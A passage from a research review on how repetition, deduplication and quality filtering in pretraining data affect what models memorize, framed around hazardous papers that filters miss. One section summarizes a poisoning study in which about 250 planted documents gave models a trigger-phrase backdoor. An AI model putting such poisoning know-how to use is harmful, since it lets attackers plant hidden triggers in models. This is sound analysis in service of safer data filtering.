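The repeats discussed so far are exact copies. A hazardous result may also appear in the corpus as a preprint, a translation and a summary in a review article. A filter with an English word list could catch the preprint but miss the translation. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) asked whether texts with the same meaning act as copies of each other during training.

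Researchers took 1,000 web documents and made altered versions of each, some with typing errors, missing words or odd capital letters, and others translated into Chinese, French or German. For each version they computed the gradient, which gives the direction in which training on that text would change the model's parameters. In weak models, the gradients of a document and its translation were often no more alike than those of two unrelated documents, but in more capable models they were consistently more alike. Within a model family, larger models reached this point after fewer training steps.

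For a capable model, then, a translation of a missed paper may count as a partial repeat of that paper. We can't tell how large a part, because Kazdan and colleagues compared each altered document with random unrelated ones. Two different papers on the same subject might also have similar gradients, and without a comparison between such papers, it is hard to separate learning the same facts from learning about the same subject.

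They also measured how common such near-duplicates are in about 190 million documents from a deduplicated web corpus. They converted each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and found its closest neighbor in samples of different sizes. Up to about a million documents, the neighbors got closer at a steady rate as the sample grew. Beyond 10 million, they got closer much faster. In a corpus of 44 million machine-written documents, this speedup came at a sample size about a tenth as large. Removing exact copies from a very large corpus may therefore leave many documents that repeat each other's content.

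A third experiment provides less evidence about meaning. The researchers trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on documents drawn repeatedly from a limited pool, and the larger models' performance suffered more. But the researchers used exact copies as a stand-in for duplicates in meaning, because they could not afford to train models large enough to recognize such duplicates. The larger models also made more passes over the same pool, which would do more damage even if the models could not recognize meaning.

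### How strong a reason to cap repeats

If heavy repetition of a source makes a model worse in general, developers have a commercial reason to limit it, and the limit also applies to any hazardous papers in that source. How strong that reason is depends on how much of the training text repeats. Chai and Xiong tested this with small models on web text, code and books, with up to 32 repeats of the pool. Every mixture with repeats did worse than new text alone, but the cost was only about a quarter of what their whole-corpus law implies. For a given model and training length, their fit can be rearranged to

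extra loss ∝ f^1.10 × (R × (R − 1))^0.53

so the cost is roughly proportional to the share of repeated text and to the number of repeats. If this holds for small shares, a source that supplies 1 percent of the training tokens costs about a thirteenth as much to repeat as one that supplies 10 percent. Even when half of all tokens came from text that the model saw twice, the loss rose by at most 0.004 bits per byte.

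Developers also expect a benefit from the sources they repeat, and a random pool offers none. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) measured this benefit in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, using more than 2,000 runs with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. They mixed a scarce source, such as German text, mathematics or scientific papers, with plentiful general web text, and measured the loss on new documents from the scarce source. The best number of passes rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20, after which the models overfitted. Larger models overfitted sooner but still reached a lower loss.

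In one test with both scientific papers and Wikipedia as scarce sources, researchers used a formula fitted to the German runs to choose 17 passes over the papers and 35 over Wikipedia. A run with those numbers beat the best mixture that gave each source a share proportional to its size. The formula is based only on the gain on the scarce sources, so a developer who also cares about general ability might use fewer passes. Sedova and colleagues found that accepting somewhat lower-quality text often works better than repeating a very small selection of the best text.

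Even with a cap of 15 or 20 passes, a model would still train many times on a hazardous paper that the filter missed. None of these experiments tested how much a model learns about the subject of the repeated text. Hernandez and colleagues drew their pools at random, as did Chudnovsky and colleagues, so the pools had no particular subject. Sedova and colleagues came closer by measuring loss on new scientific papers, but that loss is an average over many fields and can fall because the model has learned how scientists write.

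How much repetition harms general ability also depends on the whole repeated source, of which the hazardous papers are a tiny part. Suppose a filter misses 50 papers of 10,000 tokens each, and duplicates and extra weight bring each one to 100 exposures. That adds up to 50 million training tokens, or 0.005 percent of a trillion-token run. Repeating so little text would barely change the held-out loss, so a developer who watches only the loss would see no reason to stop the repetition.

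## Olmo 3 and the choice between repeating good text and loosening the filter

Few developers publish how often they repeat each source. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, does so for Olmo 3, a family of language models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and also releases the training text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the size of each source before and after weighting. The last column of the table shows the second size divided by the first.

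| Source | Available tokens (billions) | Tokens in the training mix (billions) | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 8,140 | 4,510 | 0.55 |
| Science PDFs | 972 | 805 | 0.83 |
| Code | 137 | 409 | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 | 152 | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 | 50.8 | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 | 2.5 | 0.68 |
| Total | 9,310 | 5,930 | 0.64 |

The smaller model trained for one epoch on this mix, but it trained on the average arXiv paper more than twice because the mix already contains the repeats. The average science PDF appears in the mix less than once. PDFs still grew from 10.4 percent of the available text to 13.6 percent of the mix, because the team cut the web pages by a larger fraction.

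Some subjects were also repeated more than average. The team sorted the PDFs into 24 topics and weighted each one separately, with a limit of roughly four to seven repeats. To choose the weights, they trained many small models on different mixtures, fitted formulas that predict test results from the mixture, and picked the mixture with the best predicted average score. Their tests emphasize science, medical and laboratory knowledge, mathematics and code. Topics with text that helps a model answer laboratory questions therefore tend to get more weight, and a hazardous paper in one of those topics would get more weight too.

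The PDFs come from the institute's own crawler, which started from academic sites and paper repositories and collected 238 million documents up to December 2024. The team removed near-copies among the PDFs and, separately, among the web pages, so the same paper could still appear as a PDF, as a web page and in the arXiv collection. They also used a language model to check the first page of each PDF for personal data, and removed 4.9 percent of the documents as a result. The filters they describe for the pretraining text target spam, adult sites, personal data and poor text, but not dangerous knowledge.

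### How quality scores set the number of repeats

The team first removed as many duplicate web pages as they could. Exact copies made up 67 percent of the 38.7 billion pages that had passed the basic checks. The team searched for near-copies only within each of 32 portions of the corpus, so two near-copies in different portions both stayed.

The Olmo 3 team then gave each page a topic and a quality score. The scoring model learned from chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations as examples of good text, and from ordinary web pages as examples of bad text. The team discarded the duplicate counts and used the quality score to decide how often to repeat each page, whereas the K2-V2 developers repeat a page more often if it has many duplicates.

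Let x be a page's quality rank within its topic, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The average number of copies in the mix is

f(x) = 0 for x < 0.4

f(x) = C × (x − 0.4)^p × e^(λ(x − 0.4)) for x ≥ 0.4

so the worst 40 percent of pages drop out. For each topic, the team chose C, p and λ to meet two conditions. The curve had to yield the number of tokens they wanted from that topic, and the best 5 percent of pages could average at most seven copies. They found this limit by experiment. It is below the critical epoch count of about 14 that Chai and Xiong's formula would give for the smaller model.

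Suppose a topic should supply exactly as many training tokens as it has available, with p = 2 and λ = 0. Pages between the 50th and 55th percentiles then get 0.2 copies on average, so one in five appears once. Pages between the 75th and 80th percentiles get 2.0 copies, and the best 5 percent get 4.6. The scoring model doesn't measure danger, so a clear guide to a hazardous procedure would probably rank near the top.

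Ettinger and colleagues compared this graded curve with simple cutoffs, using 1-billion-parameter models. Keeping the best half of the pages and repeating them 1.1 times gave a loss of 1.042 bits per byte on question answering. Keeping the best tenth and repeating it 5.6 times gave almost the same loss, 1.041. The graded curve gave a lower loss of 1.000, and its advantage was larger in mathematics and code.

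### The final stages of training

After the main stage, Olmo 3 trains on 100 billion tokens of selected text while the learning rate falls to zero. About 22 percent of this annealing mix is web text ranked in the top tenth for quality. Science PDFs make up 5 percent, and a fresh crawl of scientific and educational sites makes up another 5 percent. Most of the rest is mathematics, code and machine-written exercises.

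A hazardous document's chance of appearing in the annealing mix depends heavily on its source. The team used about 2 percent of the tokens in their pool of high-quality PDFs but nearly all of the fresh crawl, so a hazardous document that the filters missed in the crawl would almost certainly be in the mix. The next stage trains the model to handle long documents, and two thirds of its text comes from the annealing mix. The smaller model is therefore trained again on 33 billion of the mix's 100 billion tokens.

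Ettinger and colleagues searched the data from the late stages of training for leaked test questions, because earlier research suggests that models memorize most strongly near the end. They then trained one model with the leaks and one without. The model trained without them scored substantially lower on DROP, a reading test, although the removed text included many practice questions as well as test answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that had leaked completely, the model trained without the leak did better. The developers of Marin, another open model, saw the same effect and attribute it to a mismatch between the formats of the leaked text and the test.

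### Other published recipes

*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) gives repeat counts for the last training stage of the Comma models, which were trained on public domain and openly licensed text. In this stage, one model trains on a tenth of a large collection of scientific papers, half of the arXiv papers, and two passes over a database of open-access books. A longer-trained version goes through the same mix twice, for four passes over the books. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a Swiss family of open models, lists 4.1 trillion tokens of English web text from the top third by quality. In the Apertus models' long-context training, no document appears in more than one phase.

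Even careful accounts are approximate. Droste and colleagues planned up to 8.4 passes over scarce German pages, but they warn that they took the sizes of their sources from the datasets' own descriptions, where tokens may have been counted differently.

Closed developers disclose much less. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) observes that the developers of leading models say too little about how they filter text, citing the reports on GPT-4, Gemini, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Without the repeat counts and the hazard filter's recall, an outsider can't estimate how many hazardous papers such a model trained on, or how often.

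### Ten passes over strictly filtered text

A developer who runs out of good text can repeat it or accept worse text. Fang and colleagues compared these options using two datasets. RefinedWeb is web text after basic cleaning, and DCLM-baseline is the tenth of RefinedWeb that a quality classifier scores highest. With the same computing power, a developer can train on RefinedWeb once or on DCLM-baseline ten times.

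The largest models in the comparison had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens. The table shows their average scores on 22 tasks after training on DCLM-baseline text, with three strengths of weight decay. Every row has the same total number of training tokens, so more epochs mean fewer unique tokens.

| Epochs | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
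| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 | 0.513 |

Doubling the weight decay recovers more than half of the performance lost by training for ten epochs. With this change, ten epochs of DCLM-baseline beat one epoch of RefinedWeb at every compute level tested. Fang and colleagues suggest raising weight decay in proportion to the square root of the number of epochs, which would roughly triple it for ten epochs, but doubling worked better here. In models with few training tokens per parameter, however, repeating too little text many times did worse than a single pass over RefinedWeb.

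They also tested whether good text helps more at the end of training. When DCLM-baseline made up a tenth of the training text, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.3 over 22 tasks with the good text mixed in throughout and 41.0 with it saved for last. This doesn't support Droste and colleagues' belief that a model retains late text best, but an effect on the facts in one document could easily fail to show up in such an average.

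Another set of experiments varied how many times each document was repeated. Each 7-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens, chosen in different ways from the 3.8 trillion in DCLM-baseline. With so much text to choose from, repeats didn't help. A model trained on one copy each of the best documents scored 46.1, and one trained on four copies each of a smaller number scored 44.6. The gap was wider on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, with scores of 46.0 and 38.5 percent.

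The best strategy changed when they started from only 280 billion tokens, many of them duplicates. Giving the best documents up to five copies and weaker ones fewer scored 41.2, while taking five copies of every selected document scored 40.4. The difference is small, but it points the same way as the Olmo 3 tests. (Matt Jordan worked on both projects.)

DCLM-baseline also contains near-copies, which the number of epochs doesn't count. In a version built from a large number of crawl files, 83 percent of the documents were extra near-copies of the rest. Each distinct document therefore appeared about six times on average, and a model trained for ten epochs would see it about 60 times. The ten-epoch experiments used small samples in which few documents had copies, so they didn't test that much repetition.

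### Training without a quality filter

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* which text produces the best model when computing power is not a constraint. They drew 670 million tokens at random from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter, a check for common English words, kept 50 percent of the text, and the full DCLM-baseline procedure kept 2 percent. They trained models of several sizes on each version for increasing lengths of time and measured the loss on three other text collections.

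For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, most of the filtered versions beat the unfiltered text however long the model trained. From 330 million parameters upward, the unfiltered text did better once training ran long enough. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text reached the lowest loss. Mohri and colleagues also added extra web pages with their words in random order. After about 11 billion training tokens, the scrambled pages improved a 330-million-parameter model, except when there was eight times as much scrambled text as real text. Related words still appear together on a scrambled page, so a large enough model can learn something from it.

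Their explanation is that a large model can process good and bad text in separate parts of its network, whereas a small one has to share the same parts. They illustrate this with a simple linear model that learns several separate patterns. If there are ρ patterns and the model has room for only r of them, its extra error is

σ²_(r+1) + σ²_(r+2) + … + σ²_ρ

where each σ² measures how much one pattern contributes to the predictions, in order from largest to smallest. The model learns the r most important patterns and misses the rest. Once r reaches ρ, the extra error is zero, and bad text no longer crowds out good text.

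In the simplest case, each σ² is proportional to the pattern's share of the training text. By this reasoning, giving a source extra weight would help a model with limited capacity represent a rare hazardous subject found in that source, but extra epochs over the whole corpus would not, since they leave every share unchanged. But the linear model doesn't describe how learning proceeds during training, so it can't show whether repetition helps a real language model learn a rare fact.

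The larger the corpus, the more training it takes before unfiltered text outperforms filtered text. For a 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text outperformed RefinedWeb after about one epoch with 670 million tokens of raw text, about three epochs with 2 billion, and about ten with 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extend the trend to 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl and estimate that unfiltered text would outperform filtered text at about 10^30 operations. They put the largest training runs at about 5 × 10^26, based on a model from 2025, and cite a forecast of 10^29 by 2030.

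Dropping the quality filter would not end repetition in a training run of 10^30 operations. One estimate assumes four epochs over 240 trillion tokens, which would imply a model with about 170 trillion parameters. The other assumes 600 training tokens per parameter, which would imply about 17 trillion parameters and about 42 epochs over the same data. The model would therefore train on each hazardous document that the hazard filter missed four times in the first case and about 42 times in the second.

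### How computing power explains the disagreement

The two papers tested different situations. Fang and colleagues fixed the number of training tokens and compared ten epochs of the strict dataset with one epoch of the looser one. Mohri and colleagues let training continue until they had got as much as they could out of each dataset, so the looser text also went through many epochs. A strict filter helps a model learn quickly but leaves it less to learn, which matters more as training continues. Fang and colleagues expected this, warning that when text is much scarcer than computing power, a few passes over RefinedWeb would probably beat many passes over DCLM-baseline.

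Text is unusually scarce in the 2026 experiments because they are small. The RefinedWeb filter keeps 13 percent of the 670 million raw tokens, or 87 million, which is very little for a model with a billion parameters. The same filter would keep about 31 trillion of the full 240 trillion tokens, close to the totals that Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek report for their recent models. A developer at that scale does not yet have to repeat the filtered text many times, so the 2025 comparison is closer to current practice.

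The choice of measure may also matter. Fang and colleagues mainly compared task scores, while Mohri and colleagues mainly compared losses, though Mohri's task scores showed roughly the same trends with more noise. Sedova and colleagues found that somewhat worse text often beats heavy repetition of a tiny selection, but they tested this on models with only 100 million parameters.

### Quality filters and hazard filters

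This debate is about quality filters, which select text that should make a model better in general. A hazard filter removes text that teaches something dangerous, even if that text would improve the model. A well-written paper on making a virus more transmissible could rank near the top for quality, but a hazard filter should still remove it. Mohri and colleagues give a reason to drop quality filters at very large scale, but their results are not evidence against hazard filters.

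Mistakes also do more harm in a hazard filter than in a topic classifier. The Olmo 3 topic classifier labels about 76 percent of web pages correctly. That is good enough for setting weights, because a mislabeled page just gets the wrong number of copies. A hazard filter with 76 percent recall would leave almost a quarter of the dangerous documents in the corpus.

The choice of quality filter still changes what the hazard filter has to catch. The table uses invented numbers for a loosely filtered corpus with 10,000 hazardous documents. The strict quality filter keeps a tenth of all documents, and the developer trains on them for ten epochs to make up for the lost text. The hazard filter has 95 percent recall except in the last row, where it has 90 percent.

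| Scenario | Hazardous documents before the hazard filter | Missed documents | Exposures each | Total exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose quality filter, one epoch | 10,000 | 500 | 1 | 500 |
| Strict quality filter, ten epochs | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Strict quality filter, ten epochs, hazardous documents score well | 3,000 | 150 | 10 | 1,500 |
| Loose quality filter, one epoch, lower recall | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

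If hazardous documents are of average quality, repetition leaves the total amount of hazardous text in training unchanged but draws it from fewer documents. But if they are mostly well-written papers, as in the third row, the strict quality filter keeps a larger share of them, and training for ten epochs triples the total.

Loosening the quality filter may add text that is harder for the hazard filter to classify. In the sample that Mohri and colleagues used, the English filter kept only 28 percent of the tokens, so most of the raw text was in other languages or too garbled for the filter to recognize as English. A hazard filter that starts with a list of English terms would miss much of the dangerous material in that text. It would also have more documents to check. The basic checks for Olmo 3 cut 252.6 billion web documents to 38.7 billion, so without them a hazard filter would have to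 check 6.5 times as many before duplicates were removed.

A developer who repeats good text can at least check the most repeated documents more carefully. Under the Olmo 3 curve, the best 5 percent of web pages come to about 480 million documents, and a missed hazard among them can appear in training up to seven times on average. The Olmo 3 team already used a language model to check about 150 million PDFs for personal data. In a similar check for dangerous content, starting with the most repeated pages would prevent the most exposures per document checked.

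## Planted documents: how memorization grows with the number of copies

Some researchers study what a model learns from a single document by adding their own documents to the training data. They choose a set of texts, check that the corpus doesn't already contain them, and insert each one a fixed number of times. Then they train a model and test how much of each text it has memorized. If they decide at random which texts get one copy, which get 256 and which get none, consistent differences in memorization must come from the number of copies.

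Researchers can plant harmless book passages or invented biographies in training data as stand-ins for hazardous papers that a filter missed. They can then measure how many times a model must be trained on a text before memorizing it.

### Natural duplicates

Earlier studies relied on duplicates that were already in the corpus. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-Neo, a family of models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on text from its training corpus. They collected 1,000 sequences for each combination of length (up to 500 tokens) and number of copies (up to about 900). They gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each sequence and counted the sequence as memorized if the model produced those 50 tokens exactly.

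Recall rose with the logarithm of the number of copies, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. It rose in the same way with prompt length and with model size, and a model ten times larger recalled 19 percentage points more of the sample. The largest model completed 33 percent of the sequences from a prompt of 50 tokens and 65 percent from a prompt of 450. A test may therefore find no recall only because its prompt was too short.

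These percentages are high because the sample contains far more duplicated text than the corpus does. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the 6-billion-parameter model memorized at least 1 percent of the whole corpus. They also tested GPT-2, which is about the same size as one of the GPT-Neo models but was trained on a different corpus. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent of the sequences and the GPT-Neo model completed 40 percent, so most of the GPT-Neo model's recall came from memorization rather than good guessing. But texts with hundreds of natural copies are often licenses or templates, which may be easier to memorize than a scientific paper.

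In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) removed duplicates rather than planting them. The makers of C4 had already removed many, yet one 61-word sentence still appeared 61,036 times. Lee and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on C4 as it was, another on a version without near-duplicate documents, and a third on a version without repeated strings of 50 or more tokens. Each model then generated 100,000 texts with no prompt. The table shows the share of generated tokens that belonged to a 50-token string copied from the training data.

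| Training text | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated strings removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Removing duplicates cut copying by at least 90 percent after one epoch. A second epoch doubled the number of exposures to every document, and copying rose by 40 percent in one deduplicated model and 22 percent in the other, but stayed far below the level for the original corpus. There was only one model of this size for each version of the corpus, so the exact increases are uncertain.

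Deduplication protects less well against copies that differ in wording. To find near-duplicates, Lee and colleagues compared the five-word sequences in each pair of documents. If s is the number of sequences that both documents contain, divided by the number that either contains, the chance that their search flags the pair is

1 − (1 − s^20)^450

The chance of flagging a pair of documents with similarity s is 99.5 percent for s = 0.8, 30 percent for s = 0.7 and 1.6 percent for s = 0.6. A flagged pair also had to pass a stricter comparison before it counted as a duplicate, so a preprint and a heavily revised journal version could easily both stay in the corpus.

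### The Hubble models

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens of DCLM-baseline. For each combination of model size and token count, they trained one model on the plain corpus and another on the same corpus with planted texts, for a total of eight models.

The planted texts included 1,000-character passages from popular books, obscure books and recent Wikipedia articles. Others were openings of court cases, chat logs, test questions with their answers, and invented biographies with details such as a birthplace and an email address. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, with fewer levels for the smaller sets. They also removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with the planted texts, to keep the counts accurate.

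The copies totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08 percent of the smaller corpus. That is far less than the 10 percent of training text that Chudnovsky and colleagues repeated, and the copies did no visible harm to the models' general abilities.

Researchers can detect memorization by comparing a model's loss on planted texts with its loss on similar texts that they left out of the training data. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen planted text has a lower loss than a randomly chosen text that was left out. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means the loss separates the two groups perfectly. All the models in the table were trained on 500 billion tokens, and the texts are passages from obscure books.

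| Copies | Passages, 1B model | Passages, 8B model | Biographies, 1B model | Biographies, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The 8-billion-parameter model that never saw the passages scored between 0.49 and 0.55 on the same comparisons, so one copy of a passage produced no clear sign of memorization. In the larger model, memorization was barely detectable at 4 copies and unmistakable at 64. That model memorized texts with 16 copies about as well as the smaller model memorized texts with 64, so an eightfold increase in size cut the number of copies needed to about a quarter.

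A model's loss on a text can fall long before the model can recite it. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the loss on Wikipedia passages was measurably lower at 4 copies. The model only began to recite passages word for word at 16 copies, in a test that gave it a 50-token opening and checked the 100-token continuation. The virology paper in the earlier example, with 12 exposures, would fall just short of that.

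Facts could be easier to extract. After training on 16 copies of a biography, the same model picked out a missing detail almost every time if the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but did much worse with only the person's name. For some of the planted test questions, a single copy raised the model's accuracy.

Wei and colleagues also expected models to memorize popular books better than obscure ones, because the rest of the corpus discusses popular books more. They found no noticeable difference in the smaller model and only a slight one in the larger. This suggests that related text elsewhere in the corpus does little to help a model recite a hazardous paper that filters missed, though it might still help the model understand the paper.

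### Early and late copies

Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models in which all the copies fell within one half or one quarter of the training run. The model that saw the copies only in the first quarter had not memorized the texts by the end of training. The one that saw them only in the last quarter had memorized more than a model that saw the same copies spread over the whole run. Tests during training showed that recall rose while copies were still appearing in the data and faded after the last one.

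This is direct evidence for Droste and colleagues' belief about annealing, that models retain late text best. But it doesn't show that the falling learning rate is the reason. The learning rate fell throughout these runs, to a tenth of its peak, but the late texts were also the most recent at test time. Packing all the copies into a quarter of the run also puts them closer together, which might strengthen memory by itself.

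The number of epochs also affects when a missed document appears in training. In a run of one epoch, a document with a single copy has a one in four chance of appearing in the last quarter. In a run of four epochs, it always appears there once. The model may have forgotten the three earlier exposures by then, since the 1-billion-parameter model forgot texts over the 75 billion tokens that followed the first quarter, and an epoch in a large run can last for trillions of tokens. Larger models might forget more slowly, but the timing experiments used only the smaller size.

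### Count against share

The corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens contained the same number of copies of each planted text, so each text's share of the larger corpus was a fifth as large. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the larger corpus showed less memorization on nearly every test. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus, and advise developers to dilute sensitive text with more data.

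Forgetting would explain the dilution. A text with 256 copies came up about once every 190 training steps in the shorter run and about once every 930 in the longer run, which gave the model much more time to forget the text between copies.

For repeated corpora, it matters a great deal whether memorization depends on a document's share of the corpus or on the number of times the model sees it, because extra epochs raise a missed document's count but not its share. If only the share matters, extra epochs don't make the model remember the document any better, whereas if only the count matters, they have their full effect however large the corpus is. The Hubble runs show that the count is not the only factor, but they used only two corpus sizes, so they can't establish that five copies among 500 billion tokens are memorized to the same degree as one copy among 100 billion.

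Another experiment suggests that the number of planted documents matters more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents that taught models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the study. About the same number of documents sufficed for every model from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger models trained on proportionally more ordinary text. According to Anthropic, 250 documents were enough but 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

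Two effects could have canceled out here. Larger models need fewer copies, as Hubble found, but these larger models also had more text to dilute the planted documents. To check, the researchers trained the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. The trigger started to work after roughly the same number of planted documents each time, so dilution made little difference over this fourfold range of corpus sizes. In Hubble, a fivefold range made a clear difference.

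Much of the disagreement is probably due to differences in what the models had to learn. All 250 documents taught the same simple association, so each one reinforced the others. A scientific paper contains hundreds of separate details, and a second paper repeats only some of them. Models probably also forget the trigger association more slowly than they forget facts about a virus. Ordinary text hardly ever contains the trigger phrase, so training on it does little to change the response to that phrase. Facts about a virus share their vocabulary with much of biology, and training on other biology text can overwrite them. The trigger test was also easier to pass, because any gibberish counted as success, while a question about a procedure has a particular right answer.

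A set of missed hazardous papers may resemble both experiments. If 50 papers rely on one basic technique, the model sees many varied examples of it, and the total number of exposures could matter more than their share of the training data. A temperature or quantity that appears in only one paper is more like a line in a Hubble biography, which more text would dilute. Anthropic cautions that the number may not stay constant for larger models or more complex behavior.

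### Random sequences

Memorization is hard to measure in natural language because a model can often guess the next word without having seen the text. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, avoided this problem by training small models on 100,000 random strings of 100 bits each. The most common string appeared twice as often as the second and ten times as often as the tenth, roughly as words do in natural language. They counted a string as memorized once the model predicted 90 percent of its bits correctly.

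The number of strings a model could hold grew in proportion to its parameter count, at 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. If that rate holds for a model with 8 billion parameters, it could store at least 4 billion bits. The 50 missed papers from an earlier example, at 10,000 tokens each and roughly 3 bits per token, would take up about 1.5 million bits. That is less than 0.04 percent of the capacity, so the model would have room to memorize every paper the filter missed.

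Larger models also needed fewer presentations of a string before they memorized it. Within a single run, rare strings needed fewer presentations than common ones, which seems backward at first. The reason is that the model reaches the memorization threshold for rare strings later in training, after it has had practice on the common ones. Nguyen and colleagues call this speed-up meta-memorization. For the string at rank k in the frequency order, they found

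presentations needed ∝ k^−α

with α at about 0.7 for models with 12 layers. A string ten times rarer therefore needed only a fifth as many presentations.

From α one can work out how quickly the models improved. The string at rank k appears with a frequency proportional to 1/k, so the model memorizes it at a training step t proportional to k^(1 − α). Suppose that the amount stored per presentation grows as t^β. The total that the string has received by step t is then proportional to t^(β + 1) / k. Every string needs the same 100 bits, so this total has to be the same for all k, and that requires

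β = α / (1 − α)

which is about 2.3 for these models. Each time the length of training doubled, a single presentation stored about five times as much. The trend stopped at some point in every model, but it continued to rarer strings in the larger ones.

Partway through training, Nguyen and colleagues also replaced all the strings with new ones. Accuracy dropped to chance and then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new strings after a single presentation.

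Experiments on the one-layer models suggest an explanation. The attention layer, which looks back at earlier positions, learns a general way to recognize which string it is processing, while the feedforward layers after it store the particular strings. Nguyen and colleagues took a model that had since been trained on new strings and put its old feedforward layers back. It could again reproduce some of the old strings, even with the newer attention layer. The ability to recognize strings carries over to new material, and larger models have more attention heads for this task.

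Random strings have no grammar or meaning, so getting better at language can't explain why a model memorizes them faster. If large language models behave the same way, a document that appears late in training could need fewer exposures than one that appears early. That would fit the Hubble result on late copies, though recency would explain it just as well.

A random string has no meaning to paraphrase, so these experiments don't test whether models can use what they memorize. Language models also have to divide their capacity between memorizing text and learning general patterns, but these models had no patterns to learn. They were also tiny by current standards. The 90 percent threshold allows up to ten wrong bits in a 100-bit string, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that their estimates may change with the threshold, the length of the strings and the training settings.

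### Reciting and knowing

If recall and usable knowledge always rose together, a developer could use word-for-word recall as a quick test of what a model had learned from a paper the filter missed. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) measured both in the same models. They had a language model invent 100 events, write a fact sheet about each, and turn each sheet into documents in different styles, such as news articles and encyclopedia entries. The model also wrote questions about the events, and they tested only with those it couldn't answer without the document. Then they trained several released models further on text that was 5 percent invented.

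The models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose within the first few passes over the documents, well before the strongest models could recite every document's ending. A model can therefore learn some of a document's content and still fail a recitation test.

One model trained only on the fact sheets memorized them almost completely, but its answers improved less than with any other set of invented texts. There were far fewer fact sheets than documents, so training repeated each one many more times, and they all had the same format. The experiment can't separate the effects of repetition and format. Accuracy rose almost as much on questions about events that the researchers had left out of training as on questions about the events they included, so some of the improvement must have come from learning what the invented texts were like in general.

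Several Hubble results also show a difference between reciting a text and knowing what it says. The models could complete the ID number in a biography when the prompt contained all the preceding text, but not when it contained only the person's name. For one set of reasoning questions, training on more copies in one format lowered accuracy on the same questions in another format. However, training on reworded copies of the biographies made the larger model better at questions that gave only a name.

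A training method called goldfish loss reduces recitation by leaving a small share of tokens out of the loss. The model still reads these tokens, but it isn't trained to predict them. The algorithm chooses which tokens to leave out based on the tokens just before them, so it leaves out the same ones each time a passage repeats. When the model tries to recite the passage, it has to guess at these points, and one wrong guess can throw off everything after it.

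The length of the passage makes a large difference. Suppose the algorithm leaves out 2 percent of a passage's tokens, and the model has learned the rest perfectly and guesses half of the missing ones correctly. It would then recite 50 tokens without error about 61 percent of the time, and 500 tokens less than 1 percent of the time.

*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) used planted book passages to compare ordinary training with training that leaves out 2 percent of tokens. Models were scored on how closely their output overlapped with the original text, with 1 meaning identical. After 128 exposures, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most passages. With the tokens left out, scores stayed below 0.4, and results on standard benchmarks were as good or better. The developers of the *Apertus* models adopted the same setting, but in their tests with other models, recall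 still rose slightly in the largest one at the highest numbers of repeats.

The method also works on much larger models. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that leaving out half of all tokens brought exact recall in models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters down to about the level for text they had not trained on. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024) found that a model with a quarter of its tokens left out had a higher held-out loss than an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text. It caught up once it had been trained to predict the same number of tokens, and its knowledge was comparable on most benchmarks.

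A model trained this way might be unable to recite a hazardous paper but still able to explain its method, because the algorithm leaves out only a few words and the model may learn them from another paper, in a different context. The benchmarks test general knowledge, so they don't measure how much information the model retains from a passage it can no longer recite.

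## Kimi K2: rewriting documents instead of repeating them

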